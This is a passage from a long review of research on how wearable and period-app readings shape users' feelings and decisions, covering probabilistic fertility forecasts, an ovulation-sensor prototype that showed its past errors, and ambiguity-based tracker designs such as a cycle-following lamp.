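Robson and colleagues measured the nights after a score, not the day, so their result doesn't contradict the insomnia experiments. They also sent the score only once, by email, and could not check how long anyone had looked at it, whereas a watch owner sees a new score every morning. The sample is also puzzling, because its average on a standard sleep questionnaire was 9.3, and a score above 5 usually indicates poor sleep. Only 46 people provided enough data to analyse. The result is somewhat reassuring about an occasional bad score, but it doesn't show what months of bad scores would do.

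### Labels for the same bodily signal

*On Being Told How We Feel* (Hollis et al., 2018) began with a survey of 188 people, which found strong interest in automatic tracking of stress and emotion. Many expected such a device to measure their emotions objectively. *On Being 'Fitter, Happier, and More Productive'* (Hollis, 2018), a dissertation that draws on the same survey, reports that people wanted to track stress or mood mainly to understand themselves.

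Hollis and colleagues measured 64 participants' skin conductance, which increases with sweating, and presented it as a sign of being "alert and engaged", as a sign of being "stressed", or with no interpretation. The labels significantly changed the emotions that participants reported. Participants described testing the system, yet they still deferred to it. Some set aside their own judgement because they thought the device could detect something about their emotions that they could not.

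Skin conductance rises with both excitement and stress, so either label could fit the same signal, and a person with mixed feelings might reasonably accept the device's label. Participants may also have repeated the label without feeling any different. In either case, a company that stored their answers as proof of its device's accuracy would be measuring the device's influence on them. A period app that suggests which mood to log might have the same problem.

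People seem harder to sway when they are sure of what they feel. *The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025) found that smartwatch users trusted themselves over the watch in such cases. Even so, a reading worse than they felt sometimes worried them. Some felt better after a reading more positive than their mood, but a few felt that the watch had dismissed their distress. The sample was small, and the researchers suggest participants' certainty about their feelings only as a possible reason why the results differ from earlier ones, in which positive feedback improved people's experience.

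Other wording around a reading may matter less. In her dissertation, Hollis varied the stated purpose of a tracker in two experiments, one with a stress tracker used during a mathematics exam and the other with a mood-tracking app used for 21 days. Some participants were told the goal was to reduce stress or become more positive, and others that it was to know themselves accurately. Hollis had suspected that pressure to improve would backfire, but well-being did not differ significantly between the groups in either experiment. Participants given the self-knowledge goal did, however, feel more successful and engage more with the trackers.

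### Feeling ready without running faster

Many sports watches now estimate whether the wearer has recovered enough to train hard. Carnes (2026), in *Are Predictive Metrics by Wearables “Unproductive”?*, had 19 recreational runners complete three 5-km time trials, each after a sham analysis by a made-up prototype. The device reported good recovery before one run, poor recovery before another, and no result before the remaining run.

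The runners' finishing times did not differ significantly, but they felt readier after the good report (76 against 67 on the rating scale) and afterwards rated their performance higher (86 against 74). They also found the second kilometre slightly easier and ran the fourth about five seconds faster than after the poor report. These single-kilometre differences are less convincing than the readiness and performance ratings, because comparing several kilometres makes it more likely that one will differ by chance. The run without a result is also a doubtful baseline if it was a practice run, as its label "FAM" suggests.

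Carnes and Gavriloff and colleagues found clearer effects on people's judgements than on their performance, while Draganich and Erdal found an effect on performance too. Research on expectations and mental ability is similarly divided. *Placebo- and Nocebo-Effects in Cognitive Neuroenhancement* describes one experiment in which people expected a tone to sharpen or dull their thinking. The expectation strongly changed how well they thought they had done, but not how well they did. In another experiment, students scored higher on a knowledge test because they believed the answers were flashing up too fast to see. Readings can clearly change how people report their experience, but the evidence that they change performance is weaker.

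### Would a less definite reading have less effect?

The false readings in all of these experiments were definite. The closest alternative was the unlabelled signal in the experiment by Hollis and colleagues, which people had to interpret for themselves. An unlabelled signal can't push anyone towards a particular label, but it is less helpful to someone who wants an interpretation. Unlike an unlabelled signal, a reading such as "probably stressed, but this device is often wrong" still suggests an answer, and a reader who fears the worst might notice only "probably stressed".

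Some indirect evidence supports warning users. Draganich and Erdal cite research in which people who bought an energy drink at a discount solved fewer puzzles than people who paid full price. The effect weakened when the researchers drew attention to the belief behind it, that a cheaper drink works less well. A note that sleep scores can affect the whole day might work similarly, though a drink's price is very different from a reading about one's own body.

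The effect of explaining how a reading was produced is less predictable. *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) studied explanations of an algorithm that judged users' moods. The explanations helped people who had no idea how the algorithm worked, but those who already had a theory fixated on the algorithm's flaws and lost confidence in it. That loss of confidence may be good if the algorithm is poor, but it would be bad if it led people to ignore accurate readings.

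The experiments give better support to one remedy proposed for period apps, having users log how they feel before they see a prediction. Gavriloff and colleagues collected the morning's symptoms before the watch displayed its figure, so the figure could not affect those answers. But logging first would not stop the figure from affecting users later in the day, since the effect on alertness was still present in the evening.

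To test the effect of uncertainty directly, researchers would need to give people good or bad readings in definite or uncertain form and check whether the gap between the effects of good and bad news shrinks when the form is uncertain. This takes far more people than showing that a gap exists. Suppose a definite reading shifts alertness by *d* = 0.6 and an uncertain one shifts it by half as much. Researchers would need about 44 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the first shift. For the same chance of detecting that uncertainty had halved it, they would need about 350 people in each of four groups, or 1,400 in all. The largest of the false-reading experiments described here had 114.

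## A fertility tracker that shows how often it is wrong

The false sleep and emotion readings were all stated as definite, so those experiments can't show how people respond to a forecast that comes with its error rate. Some evidence comes from a small study of a fertility tracker, which built on a proposal to replace definite predictions with probabilities.

### The proposal to show probabilities

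*Examining Menstrual Tracking to Inform the Design of Personal Informatics Tools* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2017) recommended that designers try displays that "present probabilities as an alternative to unreliable binary predictions". The researchers read 2,000 reviews of period apps, surveyed 687 people and interviewed 12 of them. Accuracy came up in 302 of the reviews, and 65 reviewers called an app unhelpful because its predictions were wrong. At the time, the app Life predicted a single day for the next period, while Clue showed a range of days.

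Users also need different things from the same forecast. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a woman avoiding pregnancy would probably want her app to overestimate the fertile window, while a woman trying to conceive might want a narrower estimate. A yes-or-no prediction can't suit both, but a probability lets each woman decide how much risk to accept. Users who aren't given a probability may make up their own. One reviewer wrote that unprotected sex after the fertile window was nothing to worry about "99% of the time", which is far too optimistic for an app that estimates ovulation from the calendar.

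The recommendation was not based on a test. Epstein, Lee and colleagues added in a short follow-up, *Exploring New Design Directions for Menstrual Tracking Technology* (2017), that developers of prediction algorithms would first need to know how much accuracy users consider acceptable.

### A forecast that allows for forgotten periods

Forgotten entries make it difficult to build a model that produces probabilities for an app to show. In *A Generative Modeling Approach to Calibrated Predictions*, Urteaga, Li and colleagues (2021) built such a model with data from Clue, where one of them worked. It gives a probability for every possible length of the next recorded cycle.

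In the model, each user has her own typical cycle length, amount of variation and tendency to forget to log a period. The model uses data from all users to estimate how these traits vary across the population, then adjusts its estimates for each user to fit her records. A new user's forecast therefore starts close to the population's pattern and moves towards her own as she logs more cycles.

The model uses a hidden number, *s*, for the periods a woman forgets to log within a recorded cycle. A recorded cycle with *s* forgotten periods is *s* + 1 actual cycles joined together. If she has a 10% chance of forgetting to log each period, about 90% of her recorded cycles are single cycles, 9% are two cycles joined and 0.9% are three. For a woman with 29-day cycles, the forecast has a tall peak near 29 days and a small one near 58. The forecast is for the next period she logs, so the small peak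 covers the chance that she forgets to log the one in between.

For the length of the true cycles, Urteaga and colleagues use a generalised Poisson distribution. It has two adjustable numbers, λ and ξ, which set the mean and the variance (the square of the standard deviation):

mean = λ / (1 − ξ)

variance = λ / (1 − ξ)³

An earlier model from the same group used the ordinary Poisson distribution, in which ξ is zero and the variance always equals the mean. If a woman's cycles average 29 days, that model gives a standard deviation of √29, or 5.4 days, however regular she is. That is about twice the 2.6 days of the woman with six fairly regular cycles. The newer model can give the same mean with a standard deviation of 3.0 days, using λ = 52.2 and ξ = −0.8.

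Both models update the forecast each day. *A generative, predictive model for menstrual cycle lengths*, which describes the earlier model, gives the example of two simulated users with cycles of about 30 days. One has forgotten to log periods before. On day 30, the model puts the chance that she has not missed an entry in the current cycle at nearly 80%, but by day 40 the chance is about 20%. For the other user, who has never missed an entry, the chance on day 40 is about 50%.

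An app could use this probability to ask a woman whether she has forgotten an entry before telling her she is ten days late. The question would be less welcome to someone with PCOS who logs carefully and often has 60-day cycles, although the model should gradually adjust to her pattern.

### Checking the calibration

Urteaga and colleagues tested the model on 50,000 Clue users aged 21 to 33 who used no contraception and had logged at least 11 cycles. They fitted it to each woman's first ten cycles and predicted the eleventh. Its single-date predictions were hardly better than the earlier model's, with a median error of about two days for both. A user who saw only a date would have noticed little difference.

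The newer model's improvement was in its probabilities. To check calibration, Urteaga and colleagues calculated the probability that each woman's forecast had given to a cycle no longer than the one she went on to record. If a forecast gives a 30% chance of a cycle of 27 days or less, and the cycle lasts 27 days, her value is 0.3. When forecasts are calibrated, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about a tenth of users in each tenth of the scale. The earlier model's values bunched in the middle, which means that its forecasts were too wide and cycles ended near the centre more often than the forecasts predicted. The newer model's values were spread more evenly, though not perfectly.

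Its 80% prediction intervals were also narrower, averaging 9.7 days against 15.2 for the earlier model. Its logarithmic score was better too, which means that on a typical forecast it assigned about 18% more probability to the cycle length the user recorded.

Both the calibration check and the score pool all users, so poor calibration among women with irregular cycles could go unnoticed. The sample also excluded teenagers, women in perimenopause and anyone who gave up before logging 11 cycles. Forecasts for those groups are probably harder to get right.

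### When an honest forecast is too wide

Urteaga and colleagues, like the critics of period apps, note that a forecast such as "within the next two weeks" is hard to act on. Part of this problem seems to come from poor modelling. The earlier model's intervals averaged about two weeks, and the newer model's average was more than a third shorter for the same women.

The rest of the width comes from natural variation in the body, and no model can remove it without overstating its certainty. An app could show a narrower range by lowering the stated probability. The newer model's 50% intervals average only 4.9 days, but half of all periods would fall outside them, and many users would see that as failure. The app could also wait until later in the cycle, when the forecast is better, but this doesn't help someone booking a holiday two months ahead.

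Urteaga and colleagues expect narrower forecasts to increase users' trust in the model and make them less likely to ignore notifications, but they did not test this with users. Their model predicts only periods. To check an ovulation forecast, an app needs a source of data other than the calendar.

### Nine women and their own data

For *Communicating Uncertainty in Fertility Prognosis* (2019), Schneider, Wayrauther and colleagues worked with VivoSensMedical, the maker of OvulaRing. OvulaRing is a vaginal sensor that measures core body temperature every five minutes and detects the shift that indicates ovulation. The company's website showed predicted ovulation days but removed each prediction once the sensor had detected ovulation, so a user who had forgotten the forecast couldn't see how wrong it had been.

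Schneider and colleagues built a prototype that kept the old predictions. It had a day view, a timeline and a calendar. For past cycles, a dashed outline marked the predicted fertile days, and blue bars showed the fertile days calculated from the detected ovulation. The prototype also showed the accuracy of the forecast and the chance of conceiving on a given day, both as percentages.

Nine women aged 22 to 43 used it for four weeks. They came from the company's pool of study volunteers and had worn the sensor for one to 50 cycles. Three were mainly using it for contraception, three were trying to conceive, and three mainly wanted to observe their bodies, with contraception as a secondary purpose. Each woman had an interview of about an hour before the four weeks and another afterward, and kept a diary of when she looked at her data and why. The group was very small, but the forecasts were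 real and some of the women used them to make serious decisions.

### Two percentages that users confused

The two percentages answer different questions:

| | Prediction accuracy | Conception probability |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How dependable is the predicted day of ovulation? | If ovulation falls on that day, how likely is conception from sex on this day? |
| Source | Variation in the user's own past ovulations | Published studies of other women |
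| Range | 0–100% | 0–30% |
| Within one cycle | Stays the same | Differs from day to day |
| Display | A number on a traffic-light colour | A bar and a number |

At least two of the nine women confused prediction accuracy with conception probability. One woman saw a prediction accuracy of 10% and a conception probability of 17% and concluded that her risk of pregnancy was low. She later realised that a poor forecast made sex riskier. Two women didn't know that the conception probability came from past studies, and two thirds of the group needed an explanation of the accuracy figure.

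Their confusion is understandable, because a woman would have to combine the two percentages to get her actual chance of conceiving on a given day. Suppose an app predicts ovulation on day 15 with a 50% chance of being right, and there is a 25% chance that ovulation comes on day 11 and a 25% chance that it comes on day 19. Suppose also that sex two days before ovulation has a 30% chance of leading to pregnancy. On day 13, the app would show 30%, but the real chance is 0.5 × 30% = 15%, because day 13 is outside the fertile window if ovulation comes on day 11 or 19. On day 9, the app would show 0%, but the real chance is 0.25 × 30% = 7.5%, because ovulation may come two days later, on day 11.

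Uncertainty about ovulation therefore lowers the risk of conception on the days that look most fertile and raises it on days that look safe, which is dangerous for a woman using the forecast as contraception. The prototype may have increased this danger by labelling any day with a conception probability of 0% "infertile", however poor the forecast was. A model that gives a probability for each possible day of ovulation could account for this uncertainty in a single percentage, but Schneider and colleagues did not try this.

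Even a correct percentage might be more detail than some users want. Two of the women said they didn't need the conception probability for contraception and only wanted to know whether to use extra protection. Contraceptive apps such as Natural Cycles give this kind of yes-or-no instruction.

### Past errors were clearer than a score

The traffic-light colours largely failed. Only four women noticed them during the study, although a researcher had explained them at the start. The bars showing the probability of conception worked better, and four women were surprised at how low even the highest bars were. One learned that the chance of conceiving was comparatively high on six days and stopped focusing only on the day of ovulation.

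Seven of the nine valued seeing predicted and detected ovulation together. Two of them had not known that the forecast could miss, or by how much, and learned what "prediction accuracy" meant from the gap between the predicted and detected days. The timeline showed these gaps better than the calendar. One flaw in the design was that when a prediction was exactly right, the two sets of bars overlapped and only the dashed outline showed that there had been a forecast.

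An accuracy score can also seem to contradict the record beside it. One woman was confused because a forecast rated 90% was far off, while one rated 47% was exactly right. Both results are possible with calibrated forecasts, since an event with a 47% chance happens almost half the time. But the score was based on how regular past ovulations were, so it may not be a true probability. Schneider and colleagues do not report whether forecasts rated 90% were right 90% of the time.

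### Accuracy read as a sign of health

Five women drew conclusions about their health or fertility from the accuracy score. Two women, with scores of 79% and 90%, took them as signs of a regular cycle and good fertility. A woman who was trying to conceive saw her score rise from 20% to 30% and felt her cycle was becoming healthier, which gave her hope. She said a fall would be "a slap in the face". She and another woman said the colours strengthened these feelings. A woman who had accepted her irregular cycles long ago was not troubled by a score of 20%.

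This interpretation is partly right, because the score measures how regular a woman's ovulations have been, and very irregular cycles can be a sign of a disorder such as PCOS. But many healthy women have cycles that vary, and a rise from 20% to 30% doesn't show that a woman is more likely to conceive. It may only mean that her past cycles have become a little more alike. A poor forecast about one's own body can look like a bad result on a medical test and make a user feel at fault, which a weather app's poor forecast doesn't do.

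The conception probabilities also had emotional effects that depended on what each woman hoped for, so no wording or colour would have suited everyone. One woman was relieved to learn that the chance on any day was at most 30%, because it meant months without a pregnancy didn't prove that something was wrong with her. The same figure discouraged another woman who was trying to conceive. A third, who feared she was pregnant, took comfort in a figure of 17%.

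### Accuracy read as a sign of safety

Women who used the sensor for contraception tended to treat the accuracy score as a measure of safety. One felt safe at 92% and allowed a wider margin around the predicted fertile days when the score fell to 70%. This is an example of appropriate reliance, because she became more careful as the forecast became less accurate. She also said the information reduced her worry.

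Another woman discovered that some of her forecasts from when she relied on them for contraception had scores of only 33% and 47%. She was shocked, and decided to rely only on forecasts with a score of at least 80% in future. That is an improvement, but it could make her overconfident. Even if the score is calibrated, a forecast rated 80% is wrong in one cycle out of five, and the score can't reflect an illness or a stressful week in the current cycle.

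One woman had expected a score of 95% and got 30%, but she kept relying on the forecast for contraception. She said it had worked well for two years. Her experience is weak evidence of safety, because even with a 3% risk of pregnancy per cycle, or about one in three over a year, she would have had a 51% chance of getting through the 22 cycles she had tracked without becoming pregnant. The score did not change her mind, but when she saw how far past predictions had been from the detected ovulations, she laughed and agreed that relying on them was dangerous. Schneider and colleagues do not report that she changed what she did.

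Seeing past errors lowered three other women's trust in the forecast and changed their behaviour. One decided to look into the cause of the errors. The other two began checking a new OvulaRing feature that estimated the chance of conception from the current cycle's temperatures. One of them was trying to conceive. Eight days before her predicted ovulation, the feature showed that she might already be fertile. The sensor detected ovulation the next day, a week earlier than predicted, and she became pregnant that cycle. If she had trusted the forecast, she would probably have missed the chance.

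The display made less difference to women who had never relied on the forecast alone. One of them preferred to go by her bodily symptoms and found the new information nice to know. Two women said they might lose interest in the forecast if its accuracy fell or its errors grew. That might be sensible, though companies have reason to fear it.

### Trust in the forecast and in the company

According to Schneider and colleagues, the display lowered trust in the forecast but raised trust in the company. If true, this would answer the worry that honesty about errors is bad for business. Several women said and did things that support the drop in trust in the forecast, but Schneider and colleagues give no quotation, count or rating to show that trust in the company rose.

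Other things could also explain a rise in trust. The company had just released the feature that used current temperatures, and a researcher contacted each woman every week to ask whether she had questions. The participants had also volunteered for the company's research, so they probably trusted the company more than most customers did. A woman who discovered the errors after an unwanted pregnancy might react very differently.

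### The five recommendations

Schneider and colleagues recommend that designers show past or possible future errors, use visuals, explain uncertainty where it appears, help users interpret it in a way that suits their goal, and personalise the display. They also advise against showing accuracy as a score that users could mistake for a health index or a guarantee of safety.

The advice to show past errors has the best support, because most of the women liked seeing them and several acted on what they saw. Schneider and colleagues saw no negative emotional effects, but nine people are too few to rule them out. If the display upset one user in ten, a random group of nine would include none of those users 39% of the time. Seven of the nine women valued the comparison, which in a random sample would be compatible with anywhere from 40% to 97% of all users valuing it. But the sample wasn't random,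 and people who dislike seeing data about their bodies are unlikely to volunteer to wear a sensor for a study.

The effect of seeing past errors is also hard to separate from everything else, because every woman saw the errors, the score and the bars together, after a long interview in which a researcher explained them. A comparison group that used only the ordinary website would have shown how much of the change came from the display. Researchers have run larger randomised trials of uncertainty displays for disease risk, but those displays have no record of a person's past forecasts to show.

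The bars worked but the colours mostly didn't, so "use visuals" is too general to be much help as advice. Schneider and colleagues suggest testing pictures of frequencies, such as a grid of 100 figures with 17 coloured in. Earlier research had found frequencies easier to understand than percentages, but Schneider and colleagues used percentages because they were simpler to build into the prototype.

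The case for explaining uncertainty where it appears is stronger, because it is based on what users did. Most of the women never opened the help page, even though they needed more information, and some who did couldn't find what they wanted. Period apps that put their caveats in help pages are likely to have the same problem.

Tailoring help to a user's goal is harder to judge. Schneider and colleagues suggest that an app should make low accuracy very obvious to women using it for contraception but avoid emphasising it to women trying to conceive, who might find it stressful. Yet the woman who became pregnant benefited from noticing how poor her forecast was. If the app had played down the inaccuracy, she might have aimed for the wrong week. It would be better for the app to suggest ways to deal with the uncertainty, such as checking temperature readings earlier.

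One participant wanted a direct warning that no reliable prediction was possible. Schneider and colleagues worry that such warnings would lead users to follow instructions instead of making informed decisions. For contraception, though, a plain warning seems safer than a percentage that a user might misread, and the app could show its record of errors below the warning.

The benefit of personalisation has the least direct support. Schneider and colleagues report that explanations worked much better when they used a woman's own data, but they did not run a controlled comparison of personal and general explanations. A record of past errors is personal, and it is least useful to new users. One of the nine women had tracked only one cycle before the study, so she had almost nothing to compare.

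### Later studies

In the closest later study, *Functional Design Requirements to Facilitate Menstrual Health Data Exploration* (2024), Lin, Lessard and colleagues showed two mock interfaces to 30 women aged 18 to 25. Both interfaces drew recorded data, such as heart rate, as a solid line and predictions as a dashed line. Participants understood from the dashes that the symptom predictions were hypothetical. For planning, they preferred a straight timeline with dates, but four said a circular one fitted their sense of the cycle better and made it easier to reflect on their bodies.

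These interfaces used simulated data, so no forecast could turn out wrong for anyone. Lin and colleagues operated them while the participants watched. Although the participants recognised that the predictions were uncertain, 27 of them imagined checking the symptom forecasts regularly to plan their tasks and prepare for discomfort. Users may understand from a dashed line that a forecast is uncertain and still rely on it just as much.

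In a survey before the interviews, 21 of the 30 women were concerned with spotting differences between their cycles, because they saw unexpected changes as possible signs of a health problem. Some users might therefore read a large forecasting error as a warning about their health, as some did with the accuracy score. Careful wording could reduce this risk. For example, the app could display "Our prediction was five days early" instead of "You ovulated five days late", which attributes the error to the woman rather than the app.

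There is still little research on such displays. Cedro and Glinkowski (2026), in *Mobile Apps for Women’s Physiology Tracking*, reviewed 40 studies of menstrual and fertility apps and concluded that future evaluations should explicitly communicate uncertainty. They linked wrong predictions to frustration, anxiety and users giving up on apps, but none of the studies in their tables tested a display of uncertainty. They warned that apps with many sensors may look more precise than the biology allows.

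More companies now have the data to show past errors. According to Oura's *Cycle Insights*, updated in June 2026, the company's ring combines ovulation detection and logged periods with period predictions. To show users how far off those predictions were, a company like this would need to keep each forecast and display it beside the date the period began.

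## Trackers that leave the interpretation to the wearer

The OvulaRing prototype showed women how far off its past forecasts had been, which helped some of them decide how much to believe the next one. But its designers still decided what every bar and percentage meant. Designers in another tradition leave some of the interpretation to users, on the theory that people may learn more about themselves when they interpret their own data.

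Gaver, Beaver and Benford (2003), in *Ambiguity as a resource for design*, made the original argument. Designers of interactive systems usually treat ambiguity as a fault to remove. Gaver and colleagues saw it as a way to raise an issue with users without dictating their response. They argued from works of art and experimental designs, not from health trackers, and distinguished three kinds of ambiguity:

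- *Ambiguity of information* comes from the way a device presents its data. If a wristband shows stress as a drifting colour, the wearer has to fill in what is missing.
- *Ambiguity of context* comes from an object that doesn't fit a familiar category. Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain*, a urinal exhibited as a sculpture, is one of their examples. A bracelet that doubles as a sleep record would be a milder one.
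- *Ambiguity of relationship* concerns the user's own attitude to the object. A watch might mark 3 p.m. as a notable moment without explaining why. The wearer would have to ask herself what had happened, and whether she wanted a record of such moments at all.

Gaver and colleagues also gave designers ten tactics, all listed in *How to Design with Ambiguity* (Di Lodovico, Houben and Colombo, 2025). Some weaken the claims a device presents, for example through imprecise representations. Others exaggerate the claims so that users wonder about them, and still others block a function that people expect.

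### How ambiguity differs from a probability

A stated probability is a definite claim about an uncertain event. If an app forecasts a 70% chance that a woman's period will start by Friday, she knows what the event is and will find out whether it happened. With enough of these forecasts, anyone can check their calibration. If the app instead shows a sky that turns from blue to orange over the month, she has to decide what orange means. She may think it means that her period is close, that she will be more irritable, or that she needs early nights. Nobody can check whether the orange was right, because the designer never specified what it meant.

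If the designer includes a key explaining that the deepest orange means a 13% chance of bleeding that day, the sky is a probability display, though one that is hard to read. Without the key, it is ambiguous, even if the data behind it are exact. An ambiguous display doesn't necessarily show how good the data are, because a designer can use the same colour to represent a precise hormone measurement or a careless guess.

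Ambiguity also suits emotions better than physical states such as ovulation and blood sugar. Homewood and Vallgårda (2020), in *Putting Phenomenological Theories to Work in the Design of Self-Tracking Technologies*, point out that clinical tests can check the physical state of the body, whereas only the person's own experience can settle what an emotion was. A user can be wrong about her ovulation or blood sugar, and the mistake may harm her.

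Researchers can't judge an ambiguous display by appropriate reliance, because the display is neither right nor wrong. Di Lodovico and colleagues suggest asking instead whether it supports interpretations and uses that the designer did not intend. This test fits the aim of leaving interpretation to the wearer, but almost any reaction except boredom would pass it, which makes it hard to show that a design has failed.

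### Many cycles in place of an average

Period apps compare a woman with a model of the typical cycle, which is why some of them label her period late. In *Multiples Over Models*, Fox and colleagues (2020) propose putting many people's differing experiences side by side instead. They combined a historical analysis of how people have made sense of menstruation with participatory experiments, in which participants help to imagine new designs.

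Letting users browse other people's records would matter most to those far from the average. A woman with 45-day cycles, almost 16 days longer than the mean that Bull and colleagues found, might find several people like her and see what they had noticed or tried. But comparing her cycles with the average is also useful, because very long cycles can be a sign of PCOS, and a handful of similar records could wrongly reassure someone who ought to see a doctor.

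Participatory experiments are good at producing ideas of this kind, but they can't show how people live with a finished device over several months. Homewood and Vallgårda set out to learn this.

### A lamp that follows the menstrual cycle

Homewood and Vallgårda took their approach from phenomenology, a branch of philosophy that studies experience as people live it. Phenomenologists accept the facts of biology but hold that those facts get their meaning from someone's life. Homewood and Vallgårda thought that most trackers treat the body as a machine for the mind to monitor and correct. They based their design decisions on five commitments, three from Rapp and Tirassa's theory of the self in self-tracking and two from the phenomenologist Drew Leder.

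| Commitment | Design decision |
|---|---|
| People build up knowledge of themselves from outside information and inner sensations | Coloured light is the only output, with no text, dates or medical facts |
| Other people influence how we understand ourselves | The lamp stands in the home, where others can see it |
| Our past and future selves affect how we feel now | The user paints the coming cycle from memories of earlier ones |
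| The body is always changing | The light changes gradually throughout the cycle |
| Our inner state affects how we experience the world | The colours can reflect a mood or try to change it |

Ambient Cycle is a lamp 60 cm wide that casts coloured light as high as two metres up a wall. The user enters her average cycle length and the current day of her cycle. On her phone, she then colours in a bar labelled only "Start of Cycle" and "End of Cycle". An earlier lamp, Crimson Wave, used preset reds, whites and pinks, so its designers decided what each phase should look like.

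The Ambient Cycle lamp is less ambiguous to its owner than to visitors, who see only a coloured wall. If she has chosen pink for menstruation, pink means that her period is due. The lamp makes a point prediction by assuming that each cycle will last as long as her average one. Homewood and Vallgårda called this a compromise. They worried that it would exclude people with irregular cycles, but without it the lamp could not have followed anyone's cycle on its own.

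The errors of such a lamp also accumulate. If the woman with six fairly regular cycles set exactly the right average and never corrected the lamp, its typical error would be 2.6 days after one cycle and 5.2 days after four, because the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of cycles. A gradual colour change can hide an error of a day or two, but not one of a week. The owner can reset the lamp if she notices the error.

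### Four months in five homes

Five women aged 24 to 42 in southern Sweden lived with the lamp for four months, and Homewood and Vallgårda interviewed each of them at the beginning and end. All five already used a period app and could keep using it, so nobody had to rely on the lamp.

Some of the women chose colours that matched how they expected to feel, and some chose colours to make themselves feel better. One picked white light and slow transitions to ease her anxiety before her period, and greens and yellows for low-energy days to remind herself that she could still get things done. Another ended her cycle with white to cheer herself up. Both women were using a rough forecast to plan their lighting here, rather than trying to learn anything from the data. That is a sensible use of a forecast, and period apps don't offer it.

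Matching colours to feelings worked less well. One woman chose an unpleasant colour for unpleasant days because it seemed logical, but then had to look at it on those days. By the end, most of the women disliked some of their choices. They knew how to change the colours, but only one did. The others switched the lamp off during the phases whose colours they disliked, so it could do little to help them reflect on those days.

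The best evidence of reflection comes from a woman who had opened her period app only when she was in pain or feeling bad. Because the lamp was on throughout her cycle, she began to think about the other days too. She had chosen green for the good ones, and decided to "pay attention if it's really good these days". Homewood and Vallgårda describe this as an experiment on herself. The experiment has the same weakness as the mood forecasts in period apps, since a green wall might make her expect to feel well and then notice that she did, although she knew the prediction was her own.

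When the lamp failed to match her moods, another woman realised that she wanted it to show how she felt at that moment, "not how I thought I would feel". She put this down to being indecisive and knowing how quickly her moods changed.

Homewood and Vallgårda had placed the lamp in the home so that it would become part of family life. Two mothers liked the idea that their children would see a certain colour and know to be gentle with them, but this apparently never happened, though Homewood and Vallgårda did not interview the families. Another woman would have been embarrassed to tell her parents-in-law what the lamp was, and they never found out, even though they often visited while it was on.

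The woman who got least from the lamp had expected to "get to know myself from the outside", but she had to supply the information herself, and she missed having text and numbers. Homewood and Vallgårda conclude that without numbers, people assume a tracker is inaccurate and obsolete. This is plausible, but some of the women's mistrust was justified, because each had an app that did the same job and the lamp didn't learn from new cycles.

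### When the lamp beat the app

Another participant's lamp no longer matched her cycle after two months, and she stopped using it. One cycle later, she turned it on again at her young son's request. The light settled on pink, her colour for menstruation, although her app predicted that her period was a week away. She doubted the lamp but packed sanitary towels for a trip the next day, and her period came.

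One participant in a study of period apps noticed that she had trusted her app more than it deserved. When a prediction failed, she said, she tended to think that her period had come at the wrong time. Then she corrected herself: "it's my body that should be correct". Her remark illustrates the critics' point that users can come to trust an app's prediction over their own bodies.

The lamp's success is weak evidence of its accuracy. If its timing had become random by then, and pink covered five days of a 29-day cycle, it would still have been pink on about one day in six. She had two definite predictions that disagreed, one from the app and one from a colour whose meaning she had fixed herself, so ambiguity did not cause her change of mind. If the pink had been open to any interpretation, it could not have contradicted the app.

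A 2026 student project leaves even more of the interpretation to the user than the lamp does. Ece Günesen, whose own health condition had made her distrust data from wearables, designed Umbra, a display that shows body signals as slowly changing symbols instead of scores. She wants to give people back the authority to interpret their own bodies. A companion object, Sibyl, prints questions for the user to think about, an idea also used by designers of AI companions. Umeå University's *Beyond the score* describes workshops in which Günesen's peers helped to develop the visual language, but no trial with users. Günesen does not present Umbra as a finite solution, and it would not tell a woman whether her period was near.

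### Eight tactics from a design workshop

Di Lodovico, Houben and Colombo ran a two-week workshop to find out whether designers could apply Gaver and colleagues' tactics to wearables. The participants were 60 master's students in design at the Politecnico di Milano, who worked in 11 teams. Each team studied a commercial tracker and looked for tensions in it, such as the conflict between feeling well and having to meet a target. It then designed an alternative. Six teams tried to ease a tension, and five exaggerated one to provoke people into thinking about it.

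Di Lodovico and colleagues derived eight tactics from the 11 concepts, in three groups. *Description* means presenting sensor data without explaining what they mean, *omission* means hiding a feature that users expect, and *extrapolation* means extending a tracker's claims beyond what is reasonable.

| Group | Tactic | Example from the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Turn uncertain data into sensory aesthetic experiences | Uwave, a neckpiece on which magnetic peaks rise with the wearer's glucose |
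| Description | Lower the data resolution | SEE, a pendant that shows ranges of heart rate as pulsing colours |
| Description | Highlight missing data | Wavy, a monthly charm with a hole that is larger the longer the tracker went unworn |
| Omission | Conceal instructions and input-output mapping | DanceSuit, which answers the wearer's movements with vibrations in random places |
| Omission | Restrict data access | MoonMood, a ball of light that shows the day's emotions only in the evening |
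| Omission | Use opaque data representations as social displays | The Void, an exhibition that turns visitors' brainwaves and facial movements into knitted pieces on the wall |
| Extrapolation | Craft assertive systems | The Bad Apple, a wristband that tightens as its demands for "good" behaviour become more extreme |
| Extrapolation | Over-estimate the system's capabilities | MatchMe, a heart-shaped sculpture that claims to detect romantic compatibility |

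The tactics vary in how much they leave open to interpretation. Wavy's hole is hardly ambiguous. It grows the longer the wearer leaves the tracker off, so its size accurately shows how much of the record is missing. It is probably the most useful of the eight for ordinary products. A period app that left a visible gap wherever it suspected a forgotten entry would give its user a reason for a strange forecast and a chance to correct it.

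MoonMood doesn't rely on ambiguity either, since its wearers choose the colours for their own emotions and know what each one means. The designers changed only the timing of the readings, to spare people a constant stream. A watch could similarly withhold an ordinary sleep score until evening, giving the wearer a day to judge her own sleep before the number could influence her.

EVA, a pair of devices for couples designed by another team, is at the other extreme. Each partner sees fruit and vegetable emojis and is told only that they stand for strong emotions the other has had that day, but the emojis are random. If a man takes a chilli emoji to mean that his girlfriend is angry, the conversation that follows may do them good, but he is wrong to think that her wristband detected anger. Unlike an ambiguous display of real data, EVA gives couples no data to interpret and hides this from them.

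MatchMe uses real data to make an absurd claim about how well suited two people are. Wristbands measure each person's arousal from sweat, heart rate and skin temperature, and a heart-shaped sculpture glows more brightly the higher the sum. Two strangers who had just run up the stairs could therefore look better suited than a calm, long-established couple. In *Ambiguity for Social Self-tracking Practices*, an earlier report on the workshop, Di Lodovico, Colombo and Rapp (2023) ask whether an established couple would question their relationship if strangers made the heart glow more. The designers hope that visitors will question the technology, but only those who recognise that the claim is absurd will do so.

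### What designers can and can't tell us

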